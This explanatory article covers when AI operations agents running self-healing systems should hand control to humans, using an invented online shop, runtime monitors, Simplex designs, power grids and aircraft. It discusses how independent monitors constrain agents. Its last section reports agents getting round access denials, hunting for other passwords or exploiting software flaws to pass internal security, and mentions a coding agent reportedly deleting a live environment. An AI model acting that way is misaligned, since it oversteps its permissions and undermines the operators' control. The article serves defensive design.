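# When automated recovery in autonomous AI systems should hand control to humans

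## What are self-healing, degraded operation and escalation?

A self-healing system is a computer system that finds and repairs its own faults without waiting for a person. Most large online services already do some of this. For example, if a program crashes, another program can detect the crash and restart it without alerting anyone. Spacecraft and driverless cars do similar things with less room for error. If a repair takes time or only partly works, the system may keep running with some functions switched off, which engineers call degraded operation. If the repair fails completely, a person has to take over. Escalation is the decision that a problem now needs a person, together with the signal that alerts them.

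This kind of repair ran on fixed scripts for most of its history. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft now offer AI agents for the job, as Tian, Bai and colleagues note in *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test of such agents on live demonstration shops. These agents use a language model to read logs, form a theory of what broke, and change the running system.

The example throughout is an invented online shop. Its payment service takes card details from the checkout page and asks an outside company, the card processor, to charge the card. An AI operations agent looks after the payment service. A response normally comes back in under a second. If none arrives within five seconds, the checkout page stops waiting, which is called a timeout. One afternoon, one payment in eight begins to time out.

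### Faults, errors and failures

The standard terms for problems in a system are failure, error and fault, as defined in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is the event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of the error.

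In the shop, the fault is a wrong number in a settings file. A new release has cut the number of connections that the payment service may open to the card processor from 50 to 5. The error is the queue of payments waiting inside the service for a free connection. The failure is the message on the customer's screen that the payment did not go through. At three in the morning, five connections are enough, so the wrong number does no harm. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant, and call it active once it produces an error. Many errors never become failures, because the system overwrites them or has spare capacity to absorb them. This leaves time for automatic repair to act before any customer notices.

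The chain also runs from one component to the next. A failure of the payment service is an external fault for the checkout page. The symptom therefore often appears some way from its cause. In data pipelines, it is usually several steps downstream, according to *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026), which describes a design for repair by language-model agents.

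Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault disappears by itself or after a simple retry, as when a network link drops for two seconds. A permanent fault, such as an error in a settings file, stays until somebody or something removes it. A single timeout could come from either kind, but an error that keeps coming back after retries points to a permanent fault. This test is imperfect because some software bugs appear only under rare combinations of load and internal state, which makes them easy to mistake for transient faults.

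Silent failures, which are wrong results that raise no error signal, are difficult to handle. Suppose the card processor charges a card but takes six seconds to reply. The checkout page has already timed out and sends the payment again, so the customer pays twice. The timeout raises an alarm, but the double charge doesn't, because every program involved has recorded a successful payment. (Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a service that delivers nothing, and call the kind described here an "unsignaled failure".) Agents also have silent failures, and *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) builds a taxonomy of them from 22 incident postmortems on a single production system.

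### The repair loop

In October 2001 IBM argued in a manifesto that the main obstacle to progress in computing was the growing complexity of software. It proposed autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that governs heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. The best-known version of the idea is in Kephart and Chess's *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), which pairs each managed element with an autonomic manager that looks after it. Current research keeps this division. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) distinguishes a managed system, which serves the users, from a managing system, which adjusts it. In the shop, the payment service is the managed system and the AI agent is the managing system.

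The manager works in a loop of four steps around a shared store of knowledge, and the initials give the name MAPE-K:

- Monitor: collect readings and, as IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2004) puts it in a set of lecture slides, organise them into situations that need analysis. The agent sees that one payment in eight now times out.
- Analyse: decide whether anything needs to change. The agent finds the queue and traces it to the new connection limit.
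- Plan: choose the change. Here that means going back to the previous release, a rollback.
- Execute: make the change on the running system.
- Knowledge: what all four steps draw on, such as past incidents, the map of which service depends on which, and the rules about what the agent may touch.

MAPE-K has no separate step for checking whether the repair worked, so the next round of monitoring has to do that. More recent designs make this check a separate step, and Eshun and colleagues list eight stages: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify and learn. A self-healing cycle is one pass of detecting a fault, diagnosing it, applying a repair and checking the result, with no human involved.

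The self-healing system that Kephart and Chess proposed already included a rule for escalation. It would match its diagnosis against known software patches, install the right one and retest. If no patch matched, it would alert a human programmer.

A language-model agent changes the analyse and plan steps. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) explains that earlier automation handled only the conditions its designers had anticipated, whereas an agent can reason about an ambiguous situation from the same logs and measurements a human engineer would read. The paper also compares today's agents to an engineer newly hired for each incident, so in MAPE-K terms the knowledge store starts out nearly empty each time.

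This wider reach makes it harder to tell when to call a human. A system that relies on a lookup table can escalate when it finds no matching entry. Eshun and colleagues warn that a language model will produce a fluent account of the cause whether or not the evidence supports it, so that signal mostly disappears. They propose that fixed rules handle familiar faults first and that the agent choose repairs only from an approved list. If nothing on the list fits, the agent can only escalate, with a written summary. The design is sensible, but they report no results from running it over time.

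*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents get the new analyse and plan steps right, using 90 repair problems on live test systems. Depending on the agent and model, the diagnosis was right in 38 to 73 percent of runs and the repair worked in 40 to 79 percent. The repair failed in 11 to 32 percent of runs with a correct diagnosis, and succeeded in 22 to 62 percent of runs with a wrong first diagnosis. Those successes sometimes came from matching a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy, and sometimes from the agent noticing that the problem persisted and reconsidering. A recovered service is therefore weak evidence that the agent understood what was wrong.

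### Three phases of operation

A system that repairs itself can be in one of three phases.

| Phase | What the system does | Who repairs it | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Offers all its functions, with full authority to act | The system | All payments run; the agent may change settings and install releases |
| Degraded | Keeps working with fewer functions or less authority | The system | Payment by instalments is off; the agent may only restart, roll back or adjust the payment service |
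| Emergency | Seeks or holds a safe state | A human, whom the system has called | The shop takes orders but charges no cards |

A safe state is a condition that the system can hold for a known time with acceptably low risk. For example, the shop might be able to keep unpaid orders for two hours before its stock reservations lapse. Switching everything off is not always a safe state, since a car can safely be off when it is parked but not when it is stopped in a motorway lane.

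The meaning of "degraded" varies between fields. Avižienis and colleagues use it for anything from a minor reduction in service to emergency service and safe shutdown. With three phases, the border between degraded and emergency depends on whether automatic repair is still running. For example, a shop that has lost half its functions is in the degraded phase as long as the agent is still working on the fault. What should trigger each change of phase is a separate design problem. In many designs, the change can be forced by a monitor, a component outside the main controller that watches the whole system, including the agent. This monitor is different from the first step of MAPE-K, which has the same name.

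### One cycle that works and one that fails

At 14:04 the alarm for payment timeouts goes off. The shop enters the degraded phase and turns off payment by instalments, which needs extra calls to the card processor. The agent reads the logs, finds the queue, compares the settings with those of the previous release and sees that the connection limit is different. At 14:09 it rolls the release back, and by 14:11 the timeouts have almost stopped. The agent watches ten more minutes of real traffic and restarts one copy of the service to check that the fix survives a restart. After writing up the incident, it returns the shop to the normal phase, and the engineer on call reads the report the next morning.

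The ten minutes and the restart are worthwhile because an alert can clear while the defect remains. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that just kept restarting programs could "solve" 8 of 18 repair tasks this way in ITBench, an earlier set of test problems. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter standard. It counts a repair only if the service recovers under continuing traffic, the fix survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, protected data are intact, and the agent has stayed within its permitted scope. The best of ten agent configurations met that standard in 64.3 percent of its runs.

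A week later the same alarm goes off, again at 14:04. The agent finds its note from last time, sees that there was a release that morning, and rolls it back, but this doesn't help. It restarts the payment service; timeouts drop for a minute while the queue is empty, then return. It doubles the connection limit, and timeouts get worse. This time the card processor has slowed down, and the checkout page is retrying every payment that times out, which adds to the load and has made some customers pay twice. No change to the payment service will fix the slow processor or the retries.

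The third attempt uses up the agent's recovery budget, a fixed limit on automatic repair. At 14:22 the monitor moves the shop into the emergency phase. The checkout page stops charging cards and saves orders as unpaid. At 14:23 the system pages the engineer with a summary of what the agent detected and tried, and the engineer accepts control at 14:31.

Both stories closely resemble runs in tests by Tian and colleagues. On one demonstration shop, a faulty release broke the checkout service at minute 62. An agent found the cause and rolled the release back at minute 65, and the service was healthy by minute 70. On another shop with the same type of fault, a different agent also identified the right service, but it first tried two useless settings changes and a patch that the safety rules blocked. It got to the rollback only two minutes before the experimenters removed the fault themselves,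 too late for the repair to take effect.

The second outcome was much more common. Across all the agents tested, no method repaired more than 2.4 percent of faults while the faults were active. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary operations because the tests ran about six faults at once, removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, and used two models that were not among the strongest available.

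### Alerting, stopping and handing over

In the second incident three separate things happened, and people often call all of them "escalating to a human".

At 14:04 the system sent an alert. An alert notifies someone of a condition but doesn't transfer control, and the engineer may be asleep and miss it. Sending more alerts doesn't transfer control either. In tests by Tian and colleagues, one agent went from about 4 incident reports per turn to more than 35 as faults accumulated, but it still rarely intervened.

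At 14:22 the system stopped making repairs and charging cards. Stopping limits the damage, but it doesn't transfer control to anyone. Between 14:22 and 14:31 neither the agent nor the engineer was working on the fault, and the shop depended entirely on its safe state.

The handover took place at 14:31. Handover is the transfer of control to a human, and it is complete only when the human has accepted it. The page at 14:23 was the signal part of escalation and did not itself transfer control. If the engineer's phone had been off, the log would still have recorded an escalation, but nobody would have been repairing the payment service.

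Approval is another arrangement, in which the agent asks a person for a single decision, such as whether to roll back a change, and keeps control of everything else.

### Too late and too often

Any escalation rule can err by calling a human too late, when the damage has spread or the time for an easy repair has passed, or by calling too often, for faults that would have cleared up without help. Avižienis and colleagues describe the same two kinds of error in the lower-level mechanisms that detect failures, which can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm.

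A made-up example illustrates the tradeoff between needless calls and late ones. Suppose the payment service has 100 bouts of timeouts a month, and 90 of them end by themselves within five minutes. If the agent calls the engineer at the first alarm, the engineer gets 100 calls, 90 of them needless. If it waits ten minutes, the engineer gets only the 10 justified calls, but each comes ten minutes late. Changing the waiting time reduces one error but increases the other.

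Needless calls cause harm beyond lost sleep. Kephart and Chess were already worried in 2003 about how to avoid overwhelming people with questions without leaving them too little information or too few options. Eshun and colleagues add that when an agent is usually right, people start to approve its requests without really looking. An agent that asks too often may therefore weaken the human review it relies on.

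Better information can reduce both errors. In the shop, checking the card processor's status page in the first minute might have settled the question. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) makes gathering more evidence one of the system's four options, along with carrying out a repair, escalating and deliberately doing nothing. The threshold for escalating depends on the agent's confidence in its diagnosis, the service's importance to the business, and how busy the people on call already are. With such a threshold, a ten-minute wait might be acceptable for a few timeouts at night but much too long once the shop has begun to charge customers twice.

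## How does a system change phase, and how does it change back?

Engineers usually write the rules for changing phase as a state machine, which is a fixed list of states and the conditions for moving between them. The example shop allows five of the six possible moves between its three phases. It forbids moving directly from emergency to normal, so after an emergency the agent must spend time in the degraded phase before it regains full authority.

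| Phase | Trigger | What the agent may do | Condition for moving back up | Who authorises the move up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None (the starting phase) | Change settings, install releases, restart, roll back | None | Nobody |
| Degraded | More than 5% of payments time out for two minutes, or the shop loses its backup link to the card processor | Restart, roll back or adjust the payment service | Timeouts below 1% and the backup link working, both for ten minutes; the fix has survived a restart | The monitor, without a human |
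| Emergency | The recovery budget runs out, 300 doubtful payments build up, or the agent acts outside its permissions | Read logs and write a summary | The engineer has found the cause, and a batch of test payments has gone through | The engineer who accepted control; the shop returns to degraded |

A payment is doubtful if the checkout page stopped waiting for the processor's reply, so the shop can't tell whether the processor charged the card. The emergency triggers also apply in the normal phase, so the shop can move directly from the normal phase to the emergency phase.

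When the shop enters the degraded phase, the agent's diagnosis of the fault may still be wrong. The agent loses the right to install releases, which limits the damage a wrong diagnosis can cause.

### Flapping, and how to stop it

The simplest rule would be a single threshold, with the shop degraded when its timeout rate is above 5% and normal when it is below. Suppose the monitor reads the rate once a minute from 14:00 and gets 4.2, 5.3, 4.7, 5.6, 4.4, 5.2, 5.8, 5.5, 4.6, 5.1, 4.3 and 5.4 percent. The shop's condition is barely changing, but the single threshold changes the phase nine times in eleven minutes. Each change switches payment by instalments off or on while customers are using it, and grants or removes the agent's permission to install releases.

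This is called flapping. Besides annoying customers, it can take working servers out of service, as flapping health checks repeatedly did at Amazon Web Services in October 2025.

The rule in the table uses separate thresholds for entering and leaving the degraded phase, which engineers call hysteresis. It also requires each condition to last. On the same readings, the rate is above 5% at 14:05, 14:06 and 14:07, so the shop enters the degraded phase at 14:07. The rate never comes near 1%, so the shop stays in that phase, having changed phase only once.

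The rule has some gaps. If the timeout rate alternated between 4% and 6% every minute, it would never stay above 5% for two minutes, and the shop would remain in the normal phase while losing one payment in twenty. A second trigger, based on the average over, say, fifteen minutes, would catch this. The exit threshold also has to be above the shop's normal timeout rate. If 1.2% of payments time out on a good day, the shop will never leave the degraded phase. At three in the morning, with 20 payments a minute, a single timeout is 5%, so the rule needs a minimum number of payments before it counts a reading.

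Dwell time is the minimum time a system must spend in a phase. The shop's ten-minute exit condition also gives the degraded phase a ten-minute dwell time. This would have mattered in the second incident, when a restart helped for only a minute. With a one-minute exit condition, the shop would have returned to normal and given the agent its full authority while the card processor was still slow.

A system that switches too quickly between modes can become unstable even if each mode is stable by itself. Hespanha and Morse showed in 1999 that the system stays stable if it spends long enough in each mode on average, provided that all the modes are stable by a common margin. The condition is usually written as a limit of N₀ + T/τ switches in any period of length T, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for a short burst. With τ at ten minutes and N₀ at 2, the shop could change phase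 at most eight times in an hour.

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, applies this result to AI agents that run a company's computer systems. In one worked example with eight operating modes, an agent may reverse its last decision only if that improves its objective by at least 10%, and the formula gives an average dwell time of about 12 seconds. With the same constants, raising the average to five minutes would require a threshold of about 1,000%. Goujon notes that the theorem's assumptions have not been shown to hold for an agent, and the book reports no measurements. For now, a company would do better to set dwell times from its own incident logs, for example by checking how long false recoveries usually last.

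A dwell time should only delay a move up to a healthier phase. If doubtful payments reach 300 one minute after the shop enters the degraded phase, the monitor shouldn't wait out the ten minutes before moving the shop down. Goujon similarly applies the dwell time to changes that loosen the policies limiting what agents may do, but lets changes that tighten them apply at once.

The emergency phase has a stronger protection against flapping, called a latch. A latched phase continues after its trigger has gone and ends only when a person resets it, like a tripped circuit breaker. The latch also keeps automatic repair disabled, which makes the emergency phase a lockout.

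### Why a person has to end the emergency

Every move down in the table is automatic, because a fault can spread faster than a person can answer a page. A needless move down also usually does limited harm. If the shop enters the degraded phase for no reason, some customers can't pay by instalments for ten minutes.

Leaving the emergency phase is different, partly because the safe state affects the measurements. Once the shop stops charging cards, no card payment can time out, so the timeout rate falls to zero within minutes even though the processor is as slow as before. With an automatic exit rule based on that rate, the shop would start charging cards again, run into the same fault and stop again. The table therefore includes test payments, which produce some evidence while the rest of the shop stays safe. The agent is also in a poor position to certify the recovery when its repairs have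 just failed.

Suppose the shop loses £40 in abandoned orders for each minute it spends in the emergency phase, and a person takes 30 minutes longer than an automatic rule to end it. Waiting for the person then costs £1,200. If restarting too early would cost £20,000 in refunds and lost customers, the automatic exit is cheaper only when there is less than a 6% chance that the fault remains. It's hard to be that confident after several failed repairs, especially since a restart can clear an alert without removing the fault.

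The answer can change with other numbers. A service that routes emergency calls causes harm every minute it is off, so keeping it in the emergency phase isn't the cautious choice. Goujon justifies immediate restrictions on the ground that refusing an action by default creates no new security risk, but that argument doesn't cover the harm from a service being unavailable.

When only a person can end a latched phase, every false alarm takes up someone's time. A company with 1,000 services and one false emergency per service per year has almost three a day. The triggers for a latched phase therefore need stronger evidence than the triggers for a phase that ends by itself. An engineer who does three resets a day may start to press the button without checking, so it helps if the monitor rejects any reset while the trigger condition still holds.

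In Goujon's scheme for policies, either of two named people can tighten a policy alone and tell others afterwards, but both must sign before anyone loosens one. A shop could do the same for its most serious emergencies, though it would need two people awake.

### Operating states in power grids

Power engineers have run their systems this way for decades. Dy Liacco (1967), in *The Adaptive Reliability Control System*, set out a design for the Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company that divided the operation of a grid into three states:

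- Preventive, which operators usually call normal. The grid meets all demand at standard frequency and voltage, and the aim is to keep doing so at the lowest cost.
- Emergency. A component is running beyond its emergency rating, for example, or the frequency is falling towards the point where important motors stall. The aim is to relieve the system while serving as many customers as possible, and cost becomes secondary.
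- Restorative. Some customers have lost their supply, and the aim is to reconnect all of them safely in the shortest time.

Each state has its own objective as well as its own triggers, and this also applies to AI agents. An agent told to process payments as cheaply as possible has the wrong goal once customers are paying twice, and cutting its permissions doesn't correct that. The change of phase should also replace the goal in its instructions.

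Dy Liacco's state diagram uses solid arrows for changes that the control system plans and dashed arrows for changes caused by unavoidable events or incorrect control actions. A shop could make the same distinction in its logs to show how often the agent's own repairs had pushed the shop into a worse phase.

Later work added more states. Fink and Carlsen (1978), in *Power/energy*, defined control objectives for different levels and types of emergency. *Improving Power System Reliability Using Multifunction Protective Relays*, by Guzmán, lists their five states as normal, alert, emergency, extreme and restoration. The alert state is the most useful addition for self-healing software. Operators keep a list of credible disturbances, such as the loss of a line, and check whether any would push the grid from its present state into an emergency (Balu, Bertram and colleagues, 1992, *On-Line Power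 System Security Analysis*). If one would, the grid is insecure even though every customer has power.

The backup link in the shop's table works the same way. When the link fails, no payment times out, but one more fault would stop all card payments, so it is a bad time for the agent to install a release. Balu and colleagues identify a weakness in this method. One dangerous item on the list makes the grid count as insecure, however unlikely that item is. A shop that listed every conceivable loss would always be in the degraded phase.

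Grid engineers differ on whether to leave recovery to humans. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, notes in its vocabulary that credible events cause the most important changes of state and that operators bring about the recovery. But Dy Liacco wanted automatic control in all three states, including restoration, with operators doing the slower work of adjusting the settings and logic that the automatic levels used. Dy Liacco argued that the speed and correctness required of emergency decisions "practically rule out manual action". The need for speed is a good argument for automatic moves down. It also applies to restoration when customers have no power, but less strongly when a shop can keep unpaid orders for two hours.

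### Airbus flight-control laws

On Airbus airliners from the A320 onwards, computers translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, using a set of rules that Airbus calls a control law. In normal law, the computers also limit what the pilot can do. For example, they keep the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) below the value at which the wing stalls, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Alternate law keeps only some of these protections. Direct law removes them all, and the stick moves the control surfaces directly.

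The A330's triggers are a good model for a monitor whose sensors aren't fully reliable. The aircraft takes three airspeed readings, and the flight-control computers normally use the middle one. If one reading strays too far from the other two, the computers reject it and average the other two. If those two then disagree by too much, the computers reject both and change to alternate law. They also change to alternate law if the agreed airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, which suggests a sensor fault more than a real loss of speed.

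Each step down transfers authority from the computers to the pilots. This works only because the pilots are already in their seats. The shop's engineer might be asleep, so the shop has to stop charging cards and wait, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

The A330 restores different functions under different rules. After a disconnection, the autopilot and automatic thrust stay off until a pilot presses a button. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the display that shows the pilot where to steer, returns by itself about a second after enough sensors agree again. When ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 in June 2009, the aircraft changed to alternate law and stayed there until the end of the flight, although the probes cleared within about a minute. The crossbars disappeared and came back several times. Once the aircraft was stalling, they showed steering guidance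 that contradicted what the pilots needed to do. One second of sensor agreement was too weak a test for restoring guidance to pilots. After the accident, European regulators received a recommendation to review whether the crossbars should return only after an action by the crew.

### Putting the trigger outside the controller

An AI agent that has crashed can't report the crash, and one with a wrong diagnosis is likely to misjudge its own repair as well. These are reasons to build a separate monitor to watch the agent's thresholds, even though letting the agent watch them itself would save that work. Dy Liacco made a similar point about protecting power lines. Even if one central computer could make every decision to disconnect a line, it would be unwise to let the whole grid depend on a single scheme.

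*Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, a design for this problem. It combines two controllers so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other, as Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the design to deep-learning systems, using three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them.

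*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with a sorting program. Suppose you have a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to prove correct, and a slow one with a proof. The fast program runs first, but it can only rearrange items, not add, delete or change them. A small verified program then checks that the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, no matter who or what wrote the fast program.

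With a physical system or a running service, there's often no way to check in advance whether an action is correct. The monitor checks something easier, namely whether the simple controller could still rescue the system afterwards. In the shop, the simple controller is a short script that stops card payments and saves orders as unpaid. One round goes like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as doubling the connection limit.
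2. The monitor reads the state of the shop from its own measurements, without asking the agent.
3. It works out the worst state that the shop could reach before the next check if the action goes ahead.
4. If the script could still keep the shop within its safe limits from that state, the action goes ahead, even if it looks like a poor idea.
5. If not, the monitor blocks the action and runs the script.

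The monitor also repeats steps 2 and 3 when the agent proposes nothing, because a fault can get worse without any help.

Let S be the set of safe states, and let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system inside S. The agent may keep control only while every state that the system could reach by the next check lies in R. R is usually smaller than S. A state in S but outside R is safe for now, but the simple controller can no longer guarantee that the system will stay safe. A monitor that intervenes only at the edge of S therefore acts too late. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2013) apply this condition to controllers that work over a network. They design the simple controller to have the largest possible region of stability, so the other controller can have any design as long as it keeps the system inside that region.

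The threshold of 300 doubtful payments in the shop's table comes from this condition. Suppose staff can check and refund at most 600 doubtful payments a day, and at worst four new ones appear every second. The monitor checks every 15 seconds, and the script needs up to 60 seconds to reach every checkout server. Another 300 doubtful payments can appear in those 75 seconds, so the monitor has to act at 300 to keep the total within 600.

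If the script took three minutes, up to 780 could appear before it finished, and no threshold would be low enough. The shop would then need a faster script or a limit on the number of card payments while the agent was making changes.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as another example of this design. The 777 has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one that uses control rules from the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

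For the guarantee to hold, Sha requires that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite all the faults the design allows for. In the shop, the agent must therefore have no password that lets it edit the monitor or the script. The script also needs reserved computing capacity, or a runaway agent could leave it with none.

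### Simplex for learned controllers and AI agents

Engineers call the wider family of such designs runtime assurance, and several groups have recently applied it to AI. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a gate inspects each action that a learned policy or language model proposes, then admits, modifies or rejects it. If the gate rejects an action, control passes to a certified fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats everything from perception to planning as one untrusted controller, and stresses that the fallback doesn't have to offer the same functions as long as it keeps the system safe or makes it safe again. *GURU* (2026), a system of agents for engineering work, repeats the arrangement at several levels of a hierarchy, with a rules engine choosing between the learned agents and validated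 tools such as solvers.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitoring loop for office agents that is close to what the shop needs. The monitor records each of the agent's actions in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, then checks the log against each safety rule. If the agent has broken a rule, the monitor pauses the agent, rolls back its work or escalates. If the log doesn't show whether the agent has broken a rule, the monitor adds one to a counter. The counter needs a limit that triggers a change of phase, because otherwise an agent could work for hours without anyone knowing whether it was breaking a rule.

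The guarantee is weaker for agents than for aircraft. Engineers can calculate R for an aircraft from the equations of flight, but nobody has such equations for a cloud service. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which checks changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure, acknowledges that its gate strictly enforces the procedure for admitting a change, but that the judgement about whether the change is a mistake remains probabilistic. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a language model proposes actions for industrial plants and an independent evaluator rules on them, but the paper explicitly doesn't claim the formal guarantees of runtime assurance.

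*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) goes further and calls it an open question how to adapt such safety methods to language-model agents at all, because these agents' failures come more from reasoning errors and ignored procedures than from broken hardware or explicit logic errors. The objection is strongest for actions whose harm depends on meaning, such as a refund to the wrong customer. A simple monitor can enforce a spending limit, a list of permitted commands or a cap on doubtful payments on any agent, because these checks don't depend on how the agent reasons. They cover most of the triggers in the shop's table but are little help in judging whether the agent's diagnosis is right.

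With Simplex, a company could also replace the language model without redoing the safety argument, because the argument depends on the gate. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, nobody had stated precisely when this holds, and one widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions. Until a company has checked that its own system meets them, it should retest the monitor whenever it changes the model.

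### When the monitor is wrong

Goujon describes a policy engine that always gives the same verdict for the same input. If an agent sends it false information, the verdict is still wrong. The facts that decide a monitor's verdict should therefore come from somewhere other than the agent under review. In the shop, the monitor should count the timeouts itself rather than rely on the agent's report.

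Independent sensors can also fail together. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 on a test flight near Perpignan stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board. Water had entered the angle-of-attack sensors during incorrect maintenance and frozen in flight, disabling them. Voting among three sensors protects against one bad reading, but two that fail in the same way can outvote the one that still works.

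The monitor's model of what the fallback can do may also be out of date. A physical fault can change how a machine responds, and then the region that engineers calculated for the healthy machine no longer applies. In software, the agent's main repair might be a rollback. If last week's release changed the format of the payment database, the previous release can no longer read it, and the rollback would fail. A monitor that still treated the rollback as available would keep approving risky actions.

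The monitor can also raise false alarms. If it checks every 15 seconds, it makes 5,760 checks a day. If one healthy reading in 10,000 looks dangerous, the shop gets about four false emergencies a week, and each needs an engineer. Requiring two bad readings in a row would reduce this to about one every 47 years, but only if the errors are independent. A stuck sensor repeats the same wrong reading, so checking it again doesn't help. The second reading should come from another source, such as the card processor's own list of completed charges.

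## Which failures need a human at once, and which cannot wait for one?

In the shop's second incident, the agent tried three repairs before the system called the engineer. Some failures need a human before the first attempt, because a wrong repair would do irreversible damage. Others can't wait for a human, because nobody could arrive in time to help. A system can sort most failures before trying a repair by checking how soon the harm will come, whether it can undo the repair, how far the effects would reach, whether the fault is new, and whether it has the authority to make the repair.

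### Time until harm and time until help

A system can safely wait for a person only if that person can fix the fault before serious harm occurs. Human response time includes diagnosing the fault as well as answering the page. In the second incident, the engineer accepted control after eight minutes but still had to work out that the card processor was slow. A company that counts only the eight minutes will overestimate how much harm its engineers can prevent.

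A short circuit on a high-voltage power line can damage equipment and destabilise generators in well under a second. Protective relays typically detect the fault and disconnect the line in about a tenth of a second. If they had to wait for an operator's approval, the disconnection would come too late to prevent the damage.

Aircraft collision avoidance leaves slightly more time. The device on board works independently of air traffic control, according to *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, a draft circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. A first warning, 20 to 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, helps the crew look for the other aircraft, but they mustn't manoeuvre yet. The instruction to climb or descend comes 15 to 35 seconds before that point, according to FAA slides. If the device then reverses or strengthens its instruction, the pilots have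 about two and a half seconds to start responding, according to the FAA's *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022). They may depart from the controller's clearance to do so, but must return to it once the conflict is over. The pilots still fly the manoeuvre themselves, but they don't have time to ask the controller first.

Auto GCAS, a system on the F-16 fighter, takes control when it predicts a crash into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The delay gives the pilot every chance to act first. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* credited the system with saving four lives early in its service. A Simplex monitor follows the same principle when it leaves the agent in control until just before a rescue would become impossible.

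Many software faults develop much more slowly. If a disk will be full in six hours, the agent has time to ask a human. A safe state can also slow down a fast failure, and the shop's safe state gives the engineer two hours.

### Can the system undo the repair?

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action completely:

- The system has a full record of the earlier state.
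- The agent can already restore that state without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Doubling the shop's connection limit meets all three conditions. Emailing customers fails the third, even if the shop deletes its own copy. Deleting production data fails the first if there is no backup, and the second if only another team can restore the backup. In either case, the deletion should wait for approval. So should deleting a live environment to rebuild it, as Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly did in December 2025.

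Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. R0 is for actions that only read, and R1 is for changes that the agent can reverse exactly. R2 is for changes whose reversal leaves a limited difference that the owner accepts, which might include a refund for a double charge. A destructive action within a closed system is R3 by default. R4 includes anything sent to outsiders and any action the classifier doesn't recognise. Their software requests approval for actions in R2 and above.

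Undoing an action can also cause damage. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed another part of it. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the colleague's work. In the shop, returning the order database to its state at 14:00 would erase every order placed since. A repair that is easy to undo after one minute may be hard to undo after an hour, so its classification as easy to undo should have an expiry time.

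The classes also depend heavily on judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI, only 75 matched the original draft, and 67 were higher. A company would do well to check the ratings by hand for the few dozen actions its agent can take. Reversibility is separate from severity, since a payment service outage does harm even if the agent can end it at any time.

### How far would it reach, and is the fault new?

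*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a network-repair system that estimates the blast radius of each repair, or how far the harm would spread if it failed, before attempting it. The system works out which services and customers would suffer, whether spare equipment could take over, and whether other work in progress would add to the harm. If the result exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the repair and calls a person.

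In the shop, restarting one of ten copies of the payment service puts about a tenth of payments at risk, while restarting all ten together puts every payment at risk. The agent could therefore have permission to restart one copy at a time, with a check after each, and need approval for anything larger.

Novelty is harder to measure. Malik's system uses statistics to find incidents that differ from known patterns, but this can miss a new fault that resembles an old one. The shop's second incident looked just like the first, so comparing symptoms would have made it seem familiar. A better test is to look for evidence of the old cause, which here was a reduced connection limit. If the limit hadn't changed this time, the fault was new and the agent had no reason to expect a rollback to work.

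When a fault is both new and fast, the system can't wait for a person and has no reliable repair. It should go to its safe state and page someone, without trying untested repairs first.

### A refused permission is not a fault

Designers build self-healing agents to get past errors, so an agent may treat "access denied" like any other error. It may retry the command, look for another password, or find a different tool that reaches the same data. These responses could count as persistence if a network link were broken, but an access denial is a decision about what the agent may do, and the agent has no authority to reverse it.

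AI agents have already used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security while pursuing their tasks. Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, discusses an OpenAI talk about these agents in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* and points out that a human colleague who did this would seem unreasonable.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests a better procedure. The agent gets permission for limited exploration, uses what it learns to look for a plan within its existing permissions, and asks for separate approval if it needs more. One approval can cover several commands if they all carry out the same decision. In the shop, if the agent lacks permission to pause the checkout page's retries, it might ask once and, if approved, pause them on every server.

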